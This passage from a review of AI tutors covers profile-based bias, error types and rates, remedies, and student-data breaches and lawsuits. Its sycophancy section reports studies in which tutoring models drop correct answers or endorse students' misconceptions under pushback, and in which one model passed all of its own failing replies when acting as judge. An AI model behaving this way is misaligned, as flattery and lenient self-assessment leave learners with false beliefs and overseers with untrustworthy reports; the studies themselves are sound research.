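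An accommodation should also rest on evidence about the particular student, such as a support plan, a request or repeated difficulty, and the tutor should drop it when the student no longer needs it. The same applies to labelling a student as at risk of failing. Gupta, Patil and colleagues acknowledge that simpler English may help students who are not fluent, but point out that the models in their audit inferred poor English from a student's background.

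Telling a model how to help also seems to work better than giving it a diagnosis. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with profiles of people with ADHD, autism or dyslexia. The questions covered planning tasks, technical explanations and personal distress, and some asked how to act more "normal". With a profile alone, the models used more headings and fewer hedging words, but were about as likely as before to encourage people to hide their traits. When the prompt also included instructions, such as to break tasks into small steps and not recommend imitating others, encouragement to hide traits fell by 44% for Claude and 36% for GPT-5. Two language models scored the replies, and they agreed well on this measure but poorly on others, such as stereotyping.

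A school could store "prefers instructions one step at a time" instead of "has ADHD". The instruction gives the model less room to stereotype the student, the student can check and correct it, and it reveals less if the data leaks. This approach would still need testing. *SYNAPSE* (2026), which describes a tutor designed for neurodivergent students, says that the support framework it discusses had not yet been tried in a deployed AI tutor.

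### Whether the difference affects learning

Profile audits compare what models write, but few researchers have measured what students learn from it. In *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025) reviewed 70 studies of the risks of language models in education. They found that computer scientists mostly studied faults in the systems, such as bias, while researchers in education and psychology studied effects on learners, such as over-reliance. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) concerns one connection between the two, whether a model's gender bias passes into the writing of students who use it.

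Without such evidence, it is hard to say how much the differences harm students, or sometimes whether they harm or help. Praise may encourage a discouraged student to revise an essay when a list of faults might make them give up. Simpler explanations may help beginners, whatever caused the model to give them. But a student who is never told that an argument lacks evidence has less chance to fix it, and over years of assignments this could matter more than the tone of the feedback. Tanya Baker, who runs the National Writing Project, an American non-profit, told The Hechinger Report that she worried Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better.

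Zhao and colleagues used a simulated student partly because deliberately giving real children biased tutoring would be unethical. A trial could avoid that problem by comparing two kinds of feedback that a school might reasonably use. Half the English learners would get feedback from a model that knew nothing about them, and half from a model told to cover the same problems in plain English. Markers who didn't know which feedback each student had received would then score the students' next essays. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD would take about 1,600 students in each group, or fewer if the researchers also had an earlier essay from each student.

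## Studies of errors made by subject tutors

A tutor that treats every student alike can still teach them something false. Researchers study such errors by checking a tutor's replies against known answers, or by planting errors and watching what learners do.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose a student has to solve 3x + 5 = 20, where the right answer is x = 5. The tutor can make four kinds of mistake, and each affects the learner profile differently.

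| Kind of error | Example | Effect on the learner profile |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong content | The tutor explains that x = 25/3 | None at first, but the student may copy the method and get later problems wrong |
| Wrong marking | The student answers 5 and the tutor marks it wrong | The estimate of the student's skill falls |
| Wrong diagnosis | The student added 5 instead of subtracting it, and the tutor explains how to divide by 3 | The profile records the wrong misconception |
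| Sound help at the wrong moment | The student is halfway through a correct solution, and the tutor supplies the rest | The profile may credit the student with the tutor's answer |

Published error rates often mix these kinds. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), a test of mathematics tutoring for pupils up to about age 14, counts both wrong calculations and right answers marked wrong as factual errors. A school would want to know which kind a tutor makes, because marking errors also corrupt the data that the tutor uses later.

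Marking errors distort knowledge tracing's estimates of what a student can do. In the earlier worked example, students who lack the skill guess correctly 20% of the time, and students who have it slip 10% of the time. If the marker is wrong one time in ten, a student without the skill gets a tick 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of the time, and a student with the skill gets a cross 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. After three ticks in a row, a tutor that treats the marks as correct estimates that about 1 in 70 such students lacks the skill, but the true figure is about 1 in 26. Students who have the skill also get nearly twice as many crosses as they should, and extra practice as a result.

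Older tutoring programs seldom had this problem, because a person wrote the content in advance and ordinary code checked the answers. *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, a blog post by the British assessment company No More Marking, argues that an AI tutor therefore has to beat human tutors as well as textbooks and intelligent tutoring systems, which it says have error rates at or near zero.

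### Wrong content, then and now

Pardos and Bhandari (2024) made the best-known early measurement in mathematics, in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*. They had a December 2022 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solve 75 problems from free algebra and statistics textbooks. Six undergraduates checked the worked solutions and rejected 32% of them. The rejection rate ranged from 25% in elementary algebra to 47% in intermediate algebra, though the second figure is based on only 15 problems. Every rejected solution had both a wrong answer and wrong steps.

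Pardos and Bhandari then tested whether ChatGPT's solutions helped people learn. They assigned 274 adults, recruited online, to practise with ChatGPT's solutions, human tutors' hints or no hints. Scores rose by 17.0 percentage points with ChatGPT's solutions, 11.6 with the human hints and 1.9 with none. The difference between ChatGPT and the human tutors could easily be chance, and the ChatGPT group had started about 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. More importantly, the researchers had removed all the wrong solutions before the experiment and replaced any topic left with fewer than eight usable problems. The result therefore applies only to correct solutions, on topics where ChatGPT was fairly reliable.

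In the University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class*, Armin Alimardani and Emma Jane describe SmartTest, a tutor that ran on GPT-4. About 35 criminal law students used it in each of five rounds in 2023. Teachers had put the questions and model answers into its prompt. In the three rounds that used short scenarios, such as whether the accused was guilty of theft, 40% to 54% of conversations contained at least one piece of incorrect or misleading feedback. In the two rounds that used simple factual questions, such as the maximum sentencing discount for a guilty plea, 6% to 27% did. SmartTest sometimes approved a wrong answer and then gave the right one.

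The same errors give a much higher rate per conversation than per reply. If a conversation has ten replies and errors occur at random, a 6% chance of an error in each reply means that 46% of conversations contain at least one. The five factual errors in Eedi's 2025 trial come to 0.14% of the model's draft messages, which would affect about 1 in 70 conversations of the same length. The comparison is rough because Alimardani and Jane also counted misleading feedback, while Eedi's figure leaves out any errors that the supervising tutors missed. The subjects also differ, since Eedi's questions have one right option and a legal scenario allows many acceptable answers and many ways of being partly right.

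Alimardani and Jane later tried newer models, including GPT-4.5 from 2025, on cases where SmartTest had given poor feedback. The newer models were not consistently better, and were sometimes worse. The choice of cases makes this a little more discouraging, because testing only where the old model had failed should have made the newer ones look better by comparison. But developers have since replaced GPT-4.5 as well, so none of these figures describes a law tutor built today.

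*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites an earlier study in which two instructors checked 30 AI explanations of logical errors in beginners' programs. Of these, 28 identified at least one real error, but half contained an incorrect statement that could mislead students, and only 10 were completely correct.

The most detailed figures for current models come from *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 30 October 2026), which tested 13 models on 200 problems in statics, the study of forces on structures that don't move. Each problem came with a diagram of a truss, a framework of bars like those in many bridges. Two independent methods of calculation had confirmed each reference answer. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 97.0% of the problems, and the weakest, GPT-5.6 Luna, solved 64.5%. The paper cites an earlier evaluation in which GPT-4 correctly answered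 14% of the statics questions on an engineering exam.

Today's error rate on this material therefore ranges from 3% to 35%, depending on the model. The developer is a poor guide to accuracy, since OpenAI made both the best and the worst model. Models released in July 2026 scored between 64.5% and 95.5%, so a school can infer little about its tutor's accuracy from knowing that it runs on "the latest AI". The ranking is somewhat uncertain because each model tried each problem only once and the researchers gave some models more room to reason than others.

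Accuracy no longer seems to be the main problem for AI mathematics tutors. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026) reports that teaching mathematics with AI is fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026), in the education magazine Tes, reports that one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback. It adds that the British government plans to offer AI tutors to disadvantaged pupils, although the researchers called the evidence base for them "lacking". StudentBench, by contrast, found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains in GRE mathematics. One possible reason for the difference is that every tutor in StudentBench started with a list of the student's mistakes, which left the AI with less diagnosing to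 do.

StudentBench also has a rougher measure of accuracy, which is how often students disputed the answer keys that the AI tutors wrote for their own practice problems. Northcutt and colleagues found that students disputed about 11% of the quantitative practice answers from GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate of any tutor. Some of those students were surely wrong, so 11% is not an error rate. But tutors whose practice problems experts preferred also tended to get fewer disputes, which suggests that the disputes partly reflect real flaws in the practice material.

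### Wrong marking, wrong diagnosis and bad timing

Marking is easiest when each step is either right or wrong. Apostolakis and colleagues generated worked solutions to their truss problems, planted one error in each, and tested whether each model could tell if the work was correct and find the first error. The models did this correctly in 90.4% to 100% of cases. The conditions were close to ideal, since the solutions were typed in numbered steps with diagrams, and the planted error was almost always in step 1 or step 2. Real students photograph untidy pages and make several mistakes that interact. The researchers also did not grade the explanations, so a model could identify the right step for the wrong reason.

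Marking essays is much harder. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports a test of three leading systems, including the latest versions of Claude and ChatGPT in April 2026, on more than 750 psychology essays from three British universities. The AI gave the same degree classification as the human markers about half the time, and it often misjudged the best and worst essays. Human markers don't always agree with each other either, so it would be more useful to compare this result with how often a second human marker agrees with the first. A marker that pulls grades towards the middle is a particular problem for a learner profile, however, because it makes the strongest students look weaker and the weakest look stronger, and these are the students who most need different work.

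*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* cites 2023 research on students who explained code in plain English for an automatic grader. Inaccurate feedback from the grader could affect both their learning and how they responded to the system.

Diagnosis is harder to score, because a vague reply is rarely false. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) compared models' replies to students' mistakes. Only about half of the replies from SocraticLM, an existing tutoring model, were factually correct. The researchers think even this figure overstates the model's performance, because it often ignored the student's particular misconception and asked general questions, which can't be false. The best small model the researchers trained still often copied a wrong number from the problem or the student's work. GPT-5 often gave away the whole solution. A measure that counted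 only false statements would miss that failure and would favour vague tutors.

Help can also be correct but badly timed. In the teacher-built chatbots of EduWild, Liu and colleagues distinguished misreading the student from choosing the wrong kind of help. A chatbot misreads the student when it repeats the same explanation after "I still don't get it". It chooses the wrong kind of help when it understands the request well enough but asks a string of guiding questions about a definition the student only needed to look up.

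One way to improve timing is to let the tutor watch the student work. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) describes a randomised study in which 117 adults worked on paper. One group had a chat tutor, another had a tutor that could also see the page through a phone camera, and the third had a tutor that could see the page and offer help unasked. People found the help more useful when they didn't have to describe their steps, and they rated the unrequested help as supportive. All three groups improved, with no significant difference in their final scores, but with about 39 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 SD. Unrequested help may have benefited people who knew little to begin with, which would fit the expertise reversal effect, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs a separate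 test.

### Tutors that agree with the student

An AI tutor may give the right answer and then drop it when the student objects. Researchers call this sycophancy, and improving the tutor's subject knowledge does not necessarily fix it.

Apostolakis and colleagues tested this by giving each model a correct solution from a student who insisted that it was wrong. The student wrote that friends, the professor and the textbook's answer key all had a different result, and asked the model not to say that the work looked right. The table shows some of the models' results beside their scores for solving the same problems alone.

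| Model | Solved the problem | Confirmed the student's correct work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly as many problems as GPT-6 Astra but was much less reliable with a doubtful student. To separate sycophancy from inability, the researchers also considered only the problems that each model had solved by itself. Gemini 4 Argon rejected the student's correct solution to 1.6% of those problems, and GLM-5.3-Flash rejected 50.0%. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rejected 34.6% between them, compared with 12.4% for the ten others. This matters to schools that want to run a tutor on their own computers to keep student data private,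 although the researchers left out many capable open-weight models.

The test is harsh and perhaps a little unfair, because when a professor and an answer key both disagree with a student, the student is usually wrong, and a sensible human tutor would look again. The researchers did not test the models on the same correct work with a neutral prompt, so part of the rejection rate may be ordinary over-criticism. Most models did worse on problems the researchers had written than on textbook problems. If this is because the textbook solutions were in the models' training data, students working on a teacher's own questions would get the least reliable answers.

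Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested the opposite case, in which the student is wrong. They built 360 common misconceptions in six subjects into short scripted conversations and reserved 252 for the final test. In each conversation, the student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor gives a second reply, the only one that counts. The student pushes back in one of three ways. In a made-up example, a beginner in mechanics who thinks a ball gets heavier as it speeds up might defend the idea by bringing up relativity, say the teacher's notes agree, or ask the tutor to please not call it a mistake.

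GPT-5.2 endorsed or blurred the misconception in 14.2% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 14.0%, but the two models failed under different kinds of pressure.

| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced ideas from the wrong context | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| An appeal to notes, a textbook or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| A plea not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

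Failure rates were highest in chemistry (17.5%) and economics (16.9%) and lowest in biology (10.4%). GPT-5.2's failure rate varied little with the student's confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was highest, at 27.0%, when a tentative student brought in advanced ideas.

The true rates may be higher. The two models being tested also judged the replies, and Kasneci and Kasneci settled the cases where the models disagreed. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies. The two researchers checked 98 replies that both models had passed and overturned 10 of those judgements. If that held for all the replies that both models passed, the overall rate would be above 20%. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, as Gemini did between versions in the truss test. The conversations were synthetic, and nobody measured whether a student who got such a reply kept the misconception.

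Kasneci and Kasneci respond to the objections that a tutor should often defer to a teacher, for instance about notation, and that blunt correction can discourage a student, so some softening is good teaching. They accept both points, and count a reply as a failure only if it approves or obscures a misconception that the tutor should have corrected. But such failures are hard to identify, as the judges' disagreements show. A reply that gently corrects a mistake and one that politely accepts it can use nearly the same words, and a student who is hoping to be right may not notice the difference.

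### What happens when researchers plant errors

In a planted-error study, researchers make a tutor give chosen wrong answers. Unlike in a count of natural errors, they know where every error is, so they can measure how many learners notice and what the rest go on to believe.

The main study of this kind is *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics and placed it in an online course with practice problems. According to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers* (2025), 177 college students and adult learners took part. For some participants, the chatbot made a specific factual error about the topic they were learning. Everyone could consult an online textbook and search the web. Participants could report a problem using a button below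 each reply, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reporting errors.

Even so, a learner had only about a 15% chance of correctly reporting an error. Participants whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Unnoticed errors also lowered participants' confidence in their own ability.

Participants who had used chatbots less and those who were not native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Scores fell furthest among participants who knew little statistics and among women. A tutor with the same error rate for everyone can therefore still harm some learners more than others. A profile audit would not detect this, because it compares the tutor's replies and not what students do with them. The comparison was quasi-experimental, meaning that participants were not assigned to groups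 purely at random, and the researchers relied on statistical adjustment. The differences between groups of learners are the least certain findings, because they come from dividing 177 people into small subgroups.

A drop of about 35 points is very large, but it is the effect of an error on the exact point a student is practising. The average harm from a real tutor depends on how often that happens. If a tutor misleads students on 1 topic in 20, the average loss is 35 / 20, or a little under 2 points. At the 32% error rate of ChatGPT 3.5's algebra and statistics solutions, the loss would be about 11 points, which would cancel most of the 17-point gain that people made from the correct solutions. For the most accurate current models, the average harm in well-defined subjects is probably small, but it would fall heavily on the few students who got a wrong explanation, and they wouldn't know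 it was wrong.

In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) followed this up by testing two changes to the chatbot's design, making its replies shorter and making it always express uncertainty in words. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, perhaps because the argument was easier to follow, but they didn't make learners consult other sources more. Always expressing uncertainty made learners less likely to adopt wrong answers, but its effects on learning were mixed. Some learners seem to have stopped using the chatbot, so they also missed its correct help.

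### Why beginners miss errors

Participants in the 2025 study often checked a reply only when it conflicted with something they already knew. This works for an expert, but a beginner knows too little to notice most conflicts, so false statements seem as plausible as true ones, or more plausible if they match a misconception the beginner already holds. Many participants also assumed, usually correctly, that the chatbot knew more than they did, and it wrote fluently and confidently even when it was wrong. Participants who trusted it less reported errors correctly more often.

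Learners also miss errors partly because checking a reply takes effort and delays finishing the problem. Li and colleagues mention earlier findings that learners put short-term gains first and that long replies overload them. The 2025 study offered a bonus to counter this, but learners still rarely detected errors.

Students' confidence in their own judgement is a poor safeguard against AI errors. In Apostolakis and colleagues' survey of a spring 2026 statics course at Boston University, 84.2% of respondents agreed at the end of the course that they could tell whether an AI solution to a mechanics problem was correct. They may well have been better at this than the statistics beginners because they had just finished the course. But nobody tested them, and they are the kind of student who most needs to judge these solutions correctly.

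Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students how they recognise false statements from AI. Just over half of the usable comments described judging the reply by reading it, most often because it seemed illogical or unexpected. The rest described checks, of which 70% relied on something outside the model, such as the professor's slides or running the code, and 30% involved asking the same model again, including asking how confident it was. Asking again can expose an error that varies from one attempt to the next, but not one that the model makes every time. Several students had also seen a model agree with a wrong solution they had supplied, so asking "Are you sure?" may produce a different answer that is no better.

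Errors that students miss are harder to correct when an AI tutor writes a new reply for each student. If a textbook or a stored hint contains an error and each reader has a 15% chance of reporting it, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 20 readers will report it, and the publisher can then fix it for everyone. An error in an AI tutor's reply may have only one reader, so at the same reporting rate 85% of errors would never reach the developer.

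### Which remedies work

The most common remedy for tutor errors is to give the model the solution, and the evidence for it is encouraging but indirect. The guarded version of GPT-4 in the Turkish trial and the Harvard physics tutor both had correct solutions in their prompts, which kept the models' mistakes from reaching students. Both tutors also had instructions about how to teach, so the trials can't show how much the solutions contributed. The remedy suits subjects with one right answer. SmartTest had model answers in its prompt but still gave faulty feedback in about half of its scenario conversations, because the hard part was judging what the student had written.

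Some developers give the model more than a final answer. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool on Imperial College London's homework platform that splits the work into stages and lets a teacher supply some of them in advance. *LeanTutor* (2026) leaves the conversation to the language model but checks the reasoning in mathematical proofs with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by strict rules. A student cannot talk the prover into accepting a false step. However, the student's informal argument must first be translated into the prover's language, and a mistake in translation would mean that the prover correctly judges the wrong proof.

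If no teacher has written a solution, the model can produce several and compare them. Pardos and Bhandari asked ChatGPT 3.5 for ten solutions to each problem and kept the most common answer. The error rate fell to 0% in elementary algebra and 2% in the other two algebra courses, but only to 13% in statistics. Voting may help less in some subjects because the model repeats the same mistakes. If a model is right 70% of the time and its wrong answers all differ, the right answer wins the vote whenever it appears at least twice in ten attempts, which is nearly always. If the model makes the same mistake every time it is wrong, the right answer wins only about 90% of the time. If it makes that mistake on most attempts, voting makes the wrong answer even more likely to be chosen. Repeated sampling therefore removes occasional errors but leaves consistent ones, which students are most likely to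 find convincing.

Retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in the course texts and adds them to the prompt, has weaker support. It should help with facts that a book states directly, such as a sentencing rule, but it does less for arithmetic or for judging a student's reasoning. Pardos and Bhandari cite earlier work that added textbook passages to ChatGPT's prompt and still found errors, and some of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students had seen models ignore the files they attached. The University of Maryland's assistant drew on materials that instructors had selected, but the trial did not measure its accuracy.

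Human review of AI tutors has the best record. In a 2025 trial, students with Eedi's supervised AI tutor did at least as well as those with human tutors. The error rate of the human tutors working alone is unknown, so the trial cannot show whether the supervised AI was more accurate than they were or only about as accurate.

The trouble with review is the time it takes, which depends on when it happens. Pardos and Bhandari's checker needed an average of 38 seconds for each worked solution, and one check is enough for every student who later sees that solution. In a live conversation, somebody has to check every reply. If 30 students each get 20 replies in a lesson, checking them at the same speed would take more than six hours. Short chat messages would take less time than 355-word solutions, but no teacher could check them all during the lesson. Schools can review a bank of explanations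 and hints much more easily than live conversations, but using a bank instead would lose some of the flexibility that makes an AI tutor attractive.

A tutor can easily express uncertainty, but a warning on every reply doesn't help students tell which replies are wrong. Suppose 10% of a tutor's replies are wrong. If every reply has a warning, the student still faces a 10% risk each time. If the tutor instead warns on 80% of its wrong replies and only 10% of its right ones, a reply with a warning is wrong 47% of the time and a reply without one about 2% of the time. The student then knows which replies to check more carefully. Li and colleagues similarly concluded in their 2026 study that the uncertainty signal has to become more credible. That requires a model that can detect when it is likely to be wrong, and the confident errors in these studies suggest that many could not.

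Tiffany Li advises against giving chatbots to students who are meeting a concept for the first time, and suggests using them later for revision. This is sensible given how seldom beginners notice errors, but beginners also gain the most from guidance. A better compromise might be to give beginners explanations and hints that a person has checked, and to allow free conversation as they learn more. A learner profile would be useful for deciding when to do so. Prior knowledge is a safer basis for that decision than gender or first language, even though women and non-native speakers did worse in the 2025 study, because a tutor can estimate it from each student's answers and revise the estimate.

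## Cases and legal actions over student profiles

A learner profile can harm a student even when the tutor explains everything correctly. Hackers can steal it, staff can act on a mistaken label in it, and a school can use it to pressure a child for better results. Most of the evidence about these harms comes from single cases that journalists, regulators and courts have examined. Such cases can establish that a harm happened and how, often in more detail than an experiment could, because investigators read contracts, source code and internal emails. They can't establish how common the harm is, because cases become public when a hacker demands money, an employee talks to a reporter or a regulator starts an investigation, and nobody counts the companies that had the same weakness and escaped notice. Many legal cases also settle before a court decides whether the allegations were true.

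### Stolen and misused records

PowerSchool sells the databases in which thousands of school districts keep their student records. An AI tutor connected to a school's records may draw on a database like this for a student's grades or disability status. In December 2024 a college student broke into PowerSchool's systems and took Social Security numbers, medical conditions, disciplinary records and academic histories, according to NationGraph's *A 20-Year-Old Stole 62 Million Kids' Records*. Ontario's privacy commissioner found that several weaknesses had made the breach worse, including the lack of a compulsory second login check besides the password, a remote maintenance feature that was always on, and slow detection.

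PowerSchool paid a ransom of about $2.85 million in Bitcoin and received a video that supposedly showed the hacker deleting the data, but extortionists later used the stolen records to threaten school districts. A court sentenced the hacker, a student, to four years in prison in 2025.

The number of people affected by the PowerSchool breach remains uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) gives nearly 50 million students and teachers in 4,700 districts. *In re PowerSchool Holdings Customer Security Breach Litigation*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the law firms suing the company, gives more than 60 million, including parents. NationGraph's figure of 62 million students matches the hacker's claim, which is a poor source. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that Movate, a PowerSchool contractor, must face negligence claims.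 The ruling lets the case proceed but does not decide who was at fault.

PowerSchool was also sued because its college-planning program, Naviance, allegedly let outsiders track students who used it. K-12 Dive reports that the defendants, who include Chicago's public schools, denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $17.25 million, and that a final hearing is set for 19 August 2026. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), students qualify for a payment if they logged in at least once between August 2021 and January 2026, which could mean 10 million people. If all of them claimed, each would get about $1.70 before legal fees.

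The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken action against two education companies in cases involving consent and data storage. One of them, Edmodo, ran an online classroom where teachers set quizzes and held discussions. It collected students' names, email addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and device identifiers, and used the identifiers to show them advertising. Edmodo estimated that about 600,000 children under 13 used the platform in 2020, and until that year it kept children's data indefinitely.

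American law requires a company to get a parent's permission before it collects personal information from a child under 13. A school may give permission on the parents' behalf, but only if the company has told the school what it collects and uses the data only for education. Edmodo did neither, according to the FTC. A paragraph deep in its terms of service made teachers "solely responsible" for obtaining consent, but teachers could sign up without opening the terms. The paragraph also mentioned a sample permission slip but didn't link to it.

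The 2023 order against Edmodo included a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company couldn't pay. Edmodo had already closed its American service by then. The order's limits on data matter more for tutors. Edmodo may not require a child to provide more data than an activity needs, and it must delete data within a year. It must also delete any models or algorithms it built from data collected without proper permission. Knowledge tracing estimates its parameters from earlier students' logs, so a tutoring company under a similar order could lose its model as well as its records.

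In late December 2021 a hacker broke into Illuminate Education, which stored student records for schools, using the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier, the FTC alleged. The hacker reached the data of 10.1 million students, which the company had stored as plain text despite promising to encrypt it. A contractor had warned Illuminate about its security almost two years before the breach. The company took nearly two years to notify some districts, which together had more than 380,000 students. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Settlement Against Illuminate Education Highlights Expanding Enforcement of Student Data Privacy Laws* reports that the exposed data included race, disability, accommodations and coded medical information, and that the company paid $5.1 million to California, Connecticut and New York in November 2025.

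The FTC finalized its own order in June 2026. Illuminate must delete data it doesn't need and publish a schedule explaining why it collects each kind of information and when it will delete it. The draft order dealt mainly with deletion, but the final one also forbids Illuminate to collect unnecessary data. EPIC, a privacy group, credits this change partly to its own comments (*FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education*, 2026). Deletion is a stronger protection than a promise of security because hackers can't steal records that a company no longer has.

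### The Los Angeles chatbot

The three companies above kept records in databases, but the Los Angeles school district's chatbot, "Ed", raised a newer problem because it put students' records into prompts for a language model. The start-up AllHere built it under a $6 million contract. The district launched it in March 2024 as a personal assistant that would answer families' questions about grades, attendance and tests, and help improve students' work. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, promised "540,000 'schools of one'".

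To do this, Ed needed a large learner profile. Keierleber (2024), in *Whistleblower*, reports that the contract connected Ed to the system that tracks special education services and to a central store of attendance, grades, test results, parents' contact details and demographics. Chris Whiteley, a former senior engineer at AllHere, told the district and then the press that the software put students' personal information into every prompt, even when it was irrelevant to the question. When someone typed only "Hello", the reply included the student's grades and progress towards graduation. Whiteley also said that seven out of eight requests went to servers abroad, and that other companies received and logged data they didn't need.

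The same applied to siblings. In *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* (Keierleber, 2024), Whiteley says that if a mother of ten asked about her youngest son's timetable, the software would process data about all ten children to answer her.

These allegations come from one employee, Whiteley, whom AllHere had laid off, though Whiteley gave reporters source code that showed how prompts went to foreign servers. The district replied that its contract did not allow AllHere to store student data abroad without written consent. It also said that Ed had no direct connection to the central data store, but the contract called for the two to "seamlessly integrate". The district's inspector general interviewed Whiteley in July 2024.

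By then, Ed was already offline. AllHere had furloughed most of its staff in June, and the district, which had paid $3 million, later said it had unplugged the chatbot on 14 June. EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024) raised the question of what happens to student data when a vendor fails, which schools seldom ask when they sign a contract. The district has to recover or destroy its data while the people who know where it is are losing their jobs.

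AllHere filed for bankruptcy, and prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with fraud in November 2024. The charges concern investors' money, not students' data (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*). The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026 in connection with the AllHere contract, and he resigned in June (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026, *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure*). He denies wrongdoing and had not been charged with a crime as of June 2026. These events do not resolve Whiteley's privacy claims.

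A developer can avoid much of the problem that Whiteley described by fetching only the facts a question requires. To tell a parent when the school bus comes, a model needs the bus route, but not the child's disability status or a brother's algebra grade. Tutoring is harder, because almost any fact about a student might help. But adding students' history to the prompt made no detectable difference in Eedi's 2026 trial, so a tutoring company should have to show what each extra field contributes before sending it to a model.

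### Labels that follow a student

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), also not a tutor, is the best-documented case of a school system that scored every child and gave the scores to staff. From 2012, the state predicted each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, absences, suspensions, race, gender, family income and facts about the school. Staff saw green, yellow or red beside each student's name, for low, moderate or high risk.

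The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains how students were sorted into risk levels. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with a cut-off of 78.5 and a margin of error that was usually about 3 points. A student with a score of 75 was rated high risk because even 75 + 3 is below the cut-off. A student with 82 was rated low risk because 82 − 3 is above it. A student with 77 was rated moderate risk because the range from 74 to 80 includes 78.5.

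The department told schools to treat the score as a starting point for inquiry and to combine it with more recent information. Educators told The Markup that they had received little training in how the predictions worked (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023). The data could also be old. Wisconsin cancelled its tests in spring 2020, so the 2020–21 predictions for eighth-graders used tests they had taken in sixth grade.

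### False alarms

Two Black students from a suburb of Milwaukee wrote about DEWS in *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), published by The Markup, an American news site that investigates technology. They had learned of the system only when a reporter from the site contacted them. They reported that it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white ones.

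The first figure can only describe the high-risk labels, since nearly all the students labelled low risk did graduate on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied about 215,000 students. About 11% got a high-risk label and 6% a moderate one. Roughly 70% of the high-risk group, 83% of the moderate group and 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time. For 1,000 typical students, that means:

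| Label | Students | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 805 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 932 | 68 |

Of the 110 high-risk labels, 77 went to students who graduated on time, so 70% of these warnings were wrong. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of on-time graduates who got a high-risk label, was 77 out of 932, or about 8%. The system flagged 33 of the 68 students who didn't graduate on time, about half.

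If the warnings worked, some of the 77 graduated because a counsellor saw the red label and helped them, so a few of the mistakes in the table may be successes. There can't be many, because the system's measured effect on graduation was so small.

False-alarm rates can differ sharply between groups even when a label is equally reliable for both. Here is a made-up example with two groups of 1,000 students, in which more of group B fail to graduate on time:

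| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 950 | 750 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 400 |
| Labelled high risk, but graduate on time | 30 | 240 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are wrong | 60% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 3% | 32% |

A red label is equally reliable in both groups, but a student in group B who will graduate is ten times as likely to receive one as a student in group A who will graduate. The gap arises because the program rates group B as higher risk overall and so labels many more of its members. In Wisconsin, 94% of white students and 71% of Black students graduated on time in the year before The Markup's investigation, so a large gap in false alarms was likely even without any other flaw in the program.

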